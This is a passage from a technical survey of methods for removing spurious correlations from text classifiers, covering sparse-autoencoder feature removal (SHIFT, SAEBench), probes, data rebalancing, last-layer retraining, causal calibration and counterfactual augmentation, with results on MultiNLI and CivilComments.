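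The experiments covered three fine-tuning tasks. In one, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Projecting out the chosen directions reduced these answers about tenfold without lowering performance on the training task. The other two were multiple-choice tasks with a spurious correlation in the training data. The method didn't require changing the training data, but someone had to identify the right directions first.

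### SAEBench's removal score

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders. It uses eight pairs of classes, such as surgeon and psychologist for biographies, or books and CDs for product reviews. In the training data, the class coincides completely with an irrelevant attribute, which is gender for the biographies and sentiment for the reviews.

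No person inspects the features. A second probe learns to predict the nuisance from its labels, and the test switches off the n features that contribute most to that probe. The score is

(accuracy after switching off − original accuracy) / (accuracy of a probe trained for the intended label − original accuracy)

A score of 1 means that switching off the features recovered all the accuracy lost to the correlation, and 0 means it recovered none. By this formula, SHIFT's result on professors and nurses would score 0.86 before retraining.

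Typical benchmark scores are much lower. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the test five times on each of several public autoencoders and got these averages:

| Features switched off | Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 features | Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 features | Llama 3.1 8B, 32,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
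| 500 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Even the best of these settings recovers little more than a third of the lost accuracy. Switching off more features eventually stops helping, probably because the extra ones also carry information about the task. The comparison with SHIFT isn't quite fair, since SHIFT used autoencoders throughout the language model, while the benchmark uses one autoencoder at one layer.

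Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 autoencoders and found that a larger dictionary of features lowered the score for most designs. They suspect that a larger dictionary splits a concept such as gender into many narrower features, so switching off a fixed number leaves more of the concept in place. But the decline mostly persisted when they varied the number switched off, so splitting may not be the whole explanation. The exception was the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together and generally improved with size.

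It isn't clear how far to trust the score. Chanin tested it on artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark built from 16,384 known features. With ten features switched off, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders, possibly because it represents the nuisance with only one or two features and the test switches off ten regardless. With 500 switched off, better autoencoders tended to score worse (a rank correlation of −0.64 between score and true quality). The score does carry some information, since scrambling the directions of a real autoencoder reduced it to about zero, but Chanin advises against using it. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still includes it among its measures.

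### Features that mix correlated concepts

SHIFT relies on the autoencoder to separate the nuisance from the task, but autoencoders learn from correlated data too. *Feature Hedging* (2025) is about how correlated features "break narrow sparse autoencoders", which have too few features to represent everything in the activations.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a nuisance adds the direction a to the activations and a task feature adds the direction b, perpendicular to a. The autoencoder has room for only one feature, which is active with strength 1 whenever the nuisance is present. If 80% of those texts also have the task feature, the direction that minimises the average squared error is

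0.8 (a + b) + 0.2 a = a + 0.8b

Someone inspecting this feature would correctly see that it responds to the nuisance. But switching it off changes a text with both features from a + b to 0.2b, which removes most of the task feature, and leaves a text with only the nuisance at −0.8b. LEACE's output in the earlier example, y − 0.8z, has a similar fault.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how well learned features separate correlated concepts. They generated 382,459 sentences from a grammar, labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and made positive sentiment and science increasingly correlated. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder, along with ordinary linear probes, on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, they measured how closely the best single feature, or the probe's score, tracked the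 true label on new sentences.

The probes tracked the concepts substantially better than the autoencoders up to a correlation of 0.9. Their scores were stable up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond that. One autoencoder stayed stable even at a correlation of 1. It learns from the differences between pairs of inputs in which concepts change, so its training data contains information that separate sentences lack.

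Most autoencoder features predicted only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten features to reach its best accuracy. Switching off the single feature that looks most like gender would therefore probably leave much of the information about gender in place.

Mueller and colleagues also intervened on the features by setting the best feature for one concept to five times its highest normal value. They used probes for all the concepts to measure how this changed the model's final activations. Selectivity is the change in the intended concept divided by the sum of the changes in the others. It averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and type of autoencoder. Since the sum covers seven to nine other concept values, a selectivity of 0.3 means that the intended change was only two to three times the typical unintended one.

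The correlation in the autoencoder's training data can't explain most of this, because the pattern was similar at correlations of 0.1 and 0.9. Changing two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features didn't interfere with each other, and each must have moved several concepts by itself. These results don't predict how much damage SHIFT would do, because multiplying a feature's highest value by five is a much harsher intervention than switching it off, and the best feature for detecting a concept may not be the best one for controlling it. But they show that a feature can look specific to one concept in the activations and still affect others in the output.

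### Comparisons with plain probes

A sparse autoencoder seems to offer little advantage over a probe when labels for the nuisance are available. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested both with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifts between training and test data. According to Chanin's summary, plain logistic regression did better than probes built on autoencoder features. The features also looked promising for identifying spurious correlations, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simple methods without an autoencoder.

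These comparisons test how well each method detects a concept, but not whether it separates that concept from a correlated one. Klein measured how much the scores of plain probes change when an edit alters only the nuisance feature, but didn't test autoencoder features, so the two can't be compared on that measure.

### Human inspection of the features

Inspection is most useful when nobody has already identified the nuisance. Unlike UNMASK's lines of code, a learned feature may respond to a topic or a style. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting such features. The tool shows the passages that activate each feature, the classifier's errors on texts that contain the feature, and how the predicted probabilities vary with the feature's strength. Users can also enter their own text to see whether a feature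 responds. In a classifier of news topics, for example, one feature responds to sports statistics.

Someone who reads only the examples that activate a feature most strongly can misjudge it. Karvonen and colleagues describe features that seem to detect words starting with "S" but fail on an arbitrary 5% of them, because other features respond to those words instead. Switching off such a feature would not affect these exceptions. The a + 0.8b feature is harder to detect, since its strongest examples would all contain the nuisance, and the task feature would only seem to co-occur with it often.

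Inspection may also miss some of the nuisance. In SHIFT, the inspector examines only features with large estimated effects, so many weak gender features could together influence the output without any of them reaching the threshold. The unreconstructed part ε has no features to inspect, and SHIFT leaves it in place. The features an autoencoder learns also depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose, cited by Chanin, found that two training runs of the same autoencoder shared only about 30% of their features.

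The inspector's judgment is therefore better treated as a hypothesis about the classifier. For SHIFT, results on the male nurses and female professors in the balanced test set confirmed it. Without those examples, the 61.9% and 93.1% classifiers would be hard to tell apart, because the original classifier already got about 99% of the male professors and female nurses right.

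## Rebalancing the data and retraining the last layer

In the SHIFT experiment, the classifier trained on balanced data had the highest worst-group accuracy, with nothing removed from its activations. Balancing the data breaks the correlation between gender and occupation, so the last layer gains little by using gender, even if the encoder still stores it.

### Bringing κ to 0.5

Subsampling keeps every example in the small groups and discards a random part of the large ones. Reweighting keeps every example but multiplies the loss of the minority examples. For the thousand invented examples from the start, where κ = 0.9, the multiplier is 9.

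| Group | Examples | After subsampling | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, negation word | 450 | 50 | 1 | 450 |
| Contradiction, no negation word | 50 | 50 | 9 | 450 |
| Not a contradiction, negation word | 50 | 50 | 9 | 450 |
| Not a contradiction, no negation word | 450 | 450 → 50 | 1 | 450 |

Either way κ is now 0.5, and a classifier that only looks for negation words is right half the time.

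When the labels are balanced, subsampling keeps a fraction 2(1 − κ) of the data, which is 20% here, 2% at κ = 0.99 and nothing at κ = 1. Reweighting keeps all the data but puts half of the total weight on 100 examples, so an average over the weighted data is about as noisy as one over 360 equally weighted examples.

How much data balancing discards from real datasets depends on how strict the balancing is. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) lists the group sizes for MultiNLI and for CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, where the nuisance is the mention of a demographic group. Making the four CivilComments groups equal in size would leave 50,924 of the 269,038 training comments, or 19%. Doing the same with the six MultiNLI groups would leave 9,126 of the 206,175 training pairs, or 4%.

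The correlation in MultiNLI disappears if the three labels are equally common among the pairs with a negation word and equally common among the pairs without one, even if the groups are not all the same size. Balancing the labels this way keeps 86% of the pairs, but fewer than 3% of those contain a negation word, so the classifier has few examples of them to learn from.

Reweighting avoids discarding examples but may help less than the table suggests. A max-margin classifier has to score every training example at 1 or more in the correct direction, and multiplying an example's loss doesn't change that requirement. So if the classes are separable, a linear classifier trained for long enough reaches the same boundary with or without the weights, although deleting examples can move it.

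Real training stops long before that limit, but large weights cause another problem. Each entailment with a negation word needs a weight of 44 for these examples to count as much in total as entailments without one. Hill and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy collapse during training on CivilComments when they reweighted the groups or sampled the rare ones more often. On MultiNLI, it collapsed with reweighting. It didn't collapse with subsampling on either dataset.

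### Balanced training with "!!" and with word overlap

Joshi and colleagues tested whether balanced training makes a classifier unaffected by an irrelevant feature. They split MultiNLI by whether the hypothesis ends in "!!", and separately by whether more than 80% or less than 20% of its words occur in the premise. They subsampled each group until all labels were equally common, trained RoBERTa-large on one group, and tested it on both.

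Accuracy was similar in the two groups for "!!" but not for word overlap. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap had not predicted the label in their training data.

This happens because the two overlap groups require different knowledge. Recognizing that "It stayed cold for the whole week" entails the same sentence with "entire" in place of "whole" requires only knowing that the two words are synonyms. Inferring that someone who lives in northern Canada stays in a cold place requires knowledge about Canada. In contrast, adding "!!" to a sentence doesn't change the knowledge required.

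This is a harsh test, because a model trained on both balanced groups would have seen both kinds of entailment. But it explains why balancing can help with a feature the task needs without making the model invariant to it. Non-contradictions with a negation word often involve constructions that are hard to learn, such as double negation, and balancing gives these examples more influence on training. If there are too few of them to learn from, balancing to κ = 0.5 won't be enough.

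### Retraining only the last layer

Balancing the whole training set wastes most of the data on which the encoder could learn. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, balance only the data for the last layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting, works as follows:

1. Train the encoder and last layer in the ordinary way on all the training data, without nuisance labels.
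2. Throw away the last layer and freeze the encoder.
3. Take held-out data with nuisance labels, keep all of the smallest group and subsample the others to the same size.
4. Fit a new last layer to this data by logistic regression.

The procedure repeats the last two steps with ten random subsets and averages the weights. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps because the balanced sets are small. In the standard split of MultiNLI, the smallest validation group has 613 pairs, so each fit uses 3,678 pairs, less than 2% of the size of the training set.

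These are the results with BERT, in percent. Average accuracy weights the groups by their shares of the training data:

| Method | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.9 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 92.1 |
| Whole model trained on equal groups | 68.9 | – | – | – |
| Last layer retrained on equal groups | 74.7 | 82.1 | 70.1 | 87.2 |
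| Group DRO | 77.7 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 88.9 |

On MultiNLI, retraining the last layer raised accuracy in the worst group by almost nine points, while training the whole model on a balanced subset raised it by three. Group DRO did better than both, but it needs nuisance labels for the entire training set.

Retraining the last layer doesn't change the activations, and the nuisance alone can't predict the label in the balanced data. The gain therefore shows that the encoder already stored task information that a linear layer could use, and that the old last layer wasn't using it properly. Chew and colleagues' "book" and "movie" experiment supports the same conclusion, although a new last layer didn't quite close the gap there, so fine-tuning on the correlated reviews had somewhat damaged the encoder.

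Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used last-layer retraining to compare encoders in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, the comparison showed that ordinary training produces features highly competitive with those from specialised methods such as group DRO. If so, the remaining three-point gap on MultiNLI may be due more to the small balanced sets than to the encoder.

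However, retraining the last layer can only help if the earlier layers have learned the task-relevant feature. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on artificial images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. Even when the digit predicted the label perfectly, retraining could usually recover the harder feature. The exception was when the harder picture was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much more complex than a digit.

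### Features that the encoder has merged

Suppose the encoder stores only the sum T + N, where the task feature T and the nuisance feature N are each +1 or −1. The sum is 2 or −2 when T and N agree, and 0 when they disagree, as they do in both minority groups. No last layer can tell these two groups apart, however balanced its training data is. Because the groups have opposite labels, at least one of them will have an accuracy of 50% or less.

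In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined whether individual activations in an image classifier for skin lesions mixed relevant and irrelevant features. Nearly half of the benign training images showed a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86% and set 96% of the layer's weights to zero. But some of the activations that kept nonzero weights responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one.

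This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Other entries could cancel the patch's effect on the score, and Le and colleagues concede that their maps of what each entry responds to may be inaccurate. They also warn against generalising from the skin images. The accuracies are also inconclusive. After retraining, the classifier was more accurate on lesions with a patch, both benign and malignant. A classifier that took patches as a sign of a benign lesion should do worse on malignant lesions that have a patch. However, the researchers had to paste the patches onto the malignant images, and the classifier might have learned to recognise pasted patches.

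If the last layer's activations have lost part of the task feature, earlier layers may still have it. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore retrains a classifier on selected features from every layer, and reports significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. Another option is to separate the features before fitting the classifier. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) learns a linear map that splits an image's activations into a task part, a nuisance part and a remainder. A classifier trained on the task part had a worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, up from 60.2%. Learning the map required group-balanced data, so this method doesn't reduce the need for group labels.

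### Balance matters more than retraining

Earlier studies reported that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out data is as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues investigated why and found that most of the apparent benefit had another explanation.

They varied the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for the original training and the retraining, and kept the amount of data in each stage constant. Retraining gave a significant improvement only when its data was better balanced than the original training data. On MultiNLI at its natural group sizes, no version of retraining beat ordinary training.

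On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy dropped somewhat as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the best mix for this dataset over-represents the majority groups. That would make sense for a feature the task needs, such as negation, which would be correlated with contradiction even without the crowd workers' habits.

Hill and colleagues had suspected that retraining works by finding the max-margin classifier, but in the experiments the last layer hadn't converged to it after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.50 on MultiNLI and close to zero on CivilComments. So although training pushes a last layer toward the max-margin classifier, the layer may stop well short of it.

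Some methods balance the groups without knowing which group each example belongs to. Automatic feature reweighting retrains the last layer with each example weighted in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the original classifier gave the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. A biased classifier's errors come disproportionately from the minority groups, so the weighting makes the data more balanced. Hill and colleagues attribute the method's success to this improved balance.

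### The causally calibrated classifier

*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) adds a way to choose among the features. The method first fine-tunes BERT with a small final layer of activations, usually 128 entries, and a penalty that pushes these entries to be uncorrelated. It then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on the same training data with two changes to the loss.

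One change rewards the last layer for relying on entries that are necessary and sufficient for the correct label. To measure this, they set one entry at a time to zero and see what happens to the prediction. The standard lower bound from causal theory for entry j is

max( 0, P(correct label) − P(correct label with entry j set to zero) )

(The paper's formula subtracts the probability of an incorrect label instead. This would favour entries whose removal changes nothing, so it is presumably a misprint.)

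This measures an entry's effect on the model's prediction, and a nuisance can have a large effect too. In the toy classifier with weights (1, 2) for contradiction and negation, at κ = 0.9, setting the task entry to zero lowers the probability of the correct label by 0.08 on average. Setting the nuisance entry to zero lowers it by 0.15, so the nuisance looks more causal. If all four groups count equally, the average drops are 0.11 and −0.12, because removing the nuisance helps in the minority groups more than it hurts in the majority. The selection therefore can't work without the right group weights.

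The other change is inverse-propensity weighting, which divides each example's loss by the probability of its nuisance value given its label. This gives the weights of 1 and 9 in the first table, up to scale. Zhou and Zhu don't have nuisance labels, so within each class they treat the examples that the first-stage model gets right as the majority group and its errors as the minority. This recovers the groups exactly if the model simply follows negation words, but a model that has memorised its training data, as Sagawa and colleagues' BERT model nearly had, would make almost no errors to use. Zhou and Zhu acknowledge that a poor estimate leaves the loss biased.

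They compared the result with automatic feature reweighting and just train twice, two other methods that train without nuisance labels. The latter trains a second model with more weight on the examples the first one misclassified.

| Method | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just train twice | 72.6 | 78.6 | 69.3 | 91.1 |
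| Automatic feature reweighting | 73.4 | 81.4 | 68.7 | 89.8 |
| Causally calibrated classifier | 75.2 | 80.7 | 70.7 | 90.0 |

Among methods that do use nuisance labels, it scored about half a point higher than last-layer retraining in the worst group on both datasets, and 2.5 points lower than group DRO on MultiNLI. Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment only once, and the results of last-layer retraining vary by 0.7 to 0.8 points between runs, so the half-point leads are weak evidence of an improvement.

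The three parts seem to depend on each other. In one test, most low-rated reviews were in the style of Hemingway and most high-rated ones were in the style of Shakespeare. Ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 85.0%. Feature selection alone raised it to 85.8%, the weights alone to 85.7%, and decorrelation alone to 86.6%, while all three together raised it to 88.7%.

### Adding edited copies

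Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each training example in which only the nuisance is different and the label is the same. It changes the text, whereas Zhou and Zhu's counterfactuals change the activations. In a surgeon's biography, for example, the copy replaces "she" with "he" and keeps the label "surgeon". In an invented dataset with groups of 450, 50, 50 and 450 examples, the copies bring every group to 500. The method discards no data and would work even at κ = 1.

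Ideally, the copies also solve the margin problem, which balancing alone doesn't. In the earlier example, the subtle and blatant contradictions are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the non-contradictions are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). Here κ is already 0.5, yet the max-margin weights are (0.5, 0.5), so the nuisance counts as much as the task feature. Suppose we add a copy of each text with the sign of the nuisance reversed. If weights (a, b) give every text and copy a score of at least 1 in the correct direction, so do (a, −b) and the average of the two, (a, 0). The average is shorter unless b is zero, so the max-margin classifier ignores the nuisance.

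Real edits miss some of the words that carry the irrelevant feature. Swapping only the pronouns in a biography, for example, leaves the other words that hint at gender in both copies, where they still predict the occupation.

The other limit is the quality of the edits, and Klein's tests showed how easily edits of negation go wrong. A few wrong edits make a measurement less accurate, but in training they become wrong labels on the very examples where the nuisance feature changes.

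For negation, an editor can replace "never opens" with "stays closed" and keep the label. Such edits teach the classifier not to depend on the word "never", but it still has to learn how negation changes a sentence. Joshi and colleagues suggest training models to rely on each feature according to its true necessity and sufficiency for the label. That would require edits that control for a specific feature, unlike the generic edits that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton published in 2020.

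### What each method requires

| Method | Nuisance labels | Minority examples | Valid edits | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling or reweighting | Whole training set | Enough to train on | No | Train all of it |
| Last-layer retraining | Held-out set | A few hundred per group | No | Activations and last layer |
| Weights based on a model's errors | None for training, often some for tuning | Yes, unlabelled | No | Last layer or all of it |
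| Counterfactual augmentation | None, but someone must name the nuisance | No | Yes | Train all of it |
| Linear erasure | Data used to fit it | Yes | No | Activations |

Veitch and colleagues' training penalty needs about the same information as reweighting, and UNMASK can supply the nuisance labels if a line of code can detect the feature. A method that trains without nuisance labels may still need them to choose its settings. For example, Holstege and colleagues point out that automatic feature reweighting uses them for part of the validation set. They propose whitening, which needs no nuisance labels but made no significant difference on MultiNLI.

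If a few hundred labelled minority examples per group are available and only the predictions matter, last-layer retraining is the obvious method to try first. It takes little compute, and it is safer than erasure for features like negation because it doesn't destroy information that the task needs.

Erasure is still necessary when the activations must not reveal the nuisance. Last-layer retraining doesn't change the encoder, so a probe that could detect gender before can detect it just as well afterwards. Subsampling the encoder's training data doesn't hide the nuisance either, as Joshi and colleagues' probe for "!!" showed. This matters if an organisation passes activations on to others, who can train any classifier on them, and linear erasure prevents only linear classifiers from recovering the nuisance.

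Erasure also suits systems that have no last layer to retrain. A search system that compares document embeddings directly will keep grouping documents by language until someone removes the language information from the embeddings. It makes sense to balance the data before fitting the erasure, because Kumar and colleagues' projections left the classifiers of real text undamaged only when the probes' data had a κ of 0.5. The erasure guarantee then covers only balanced data, and in a collection where the two features are correlated, the task feature will still predict the nuisance feature.
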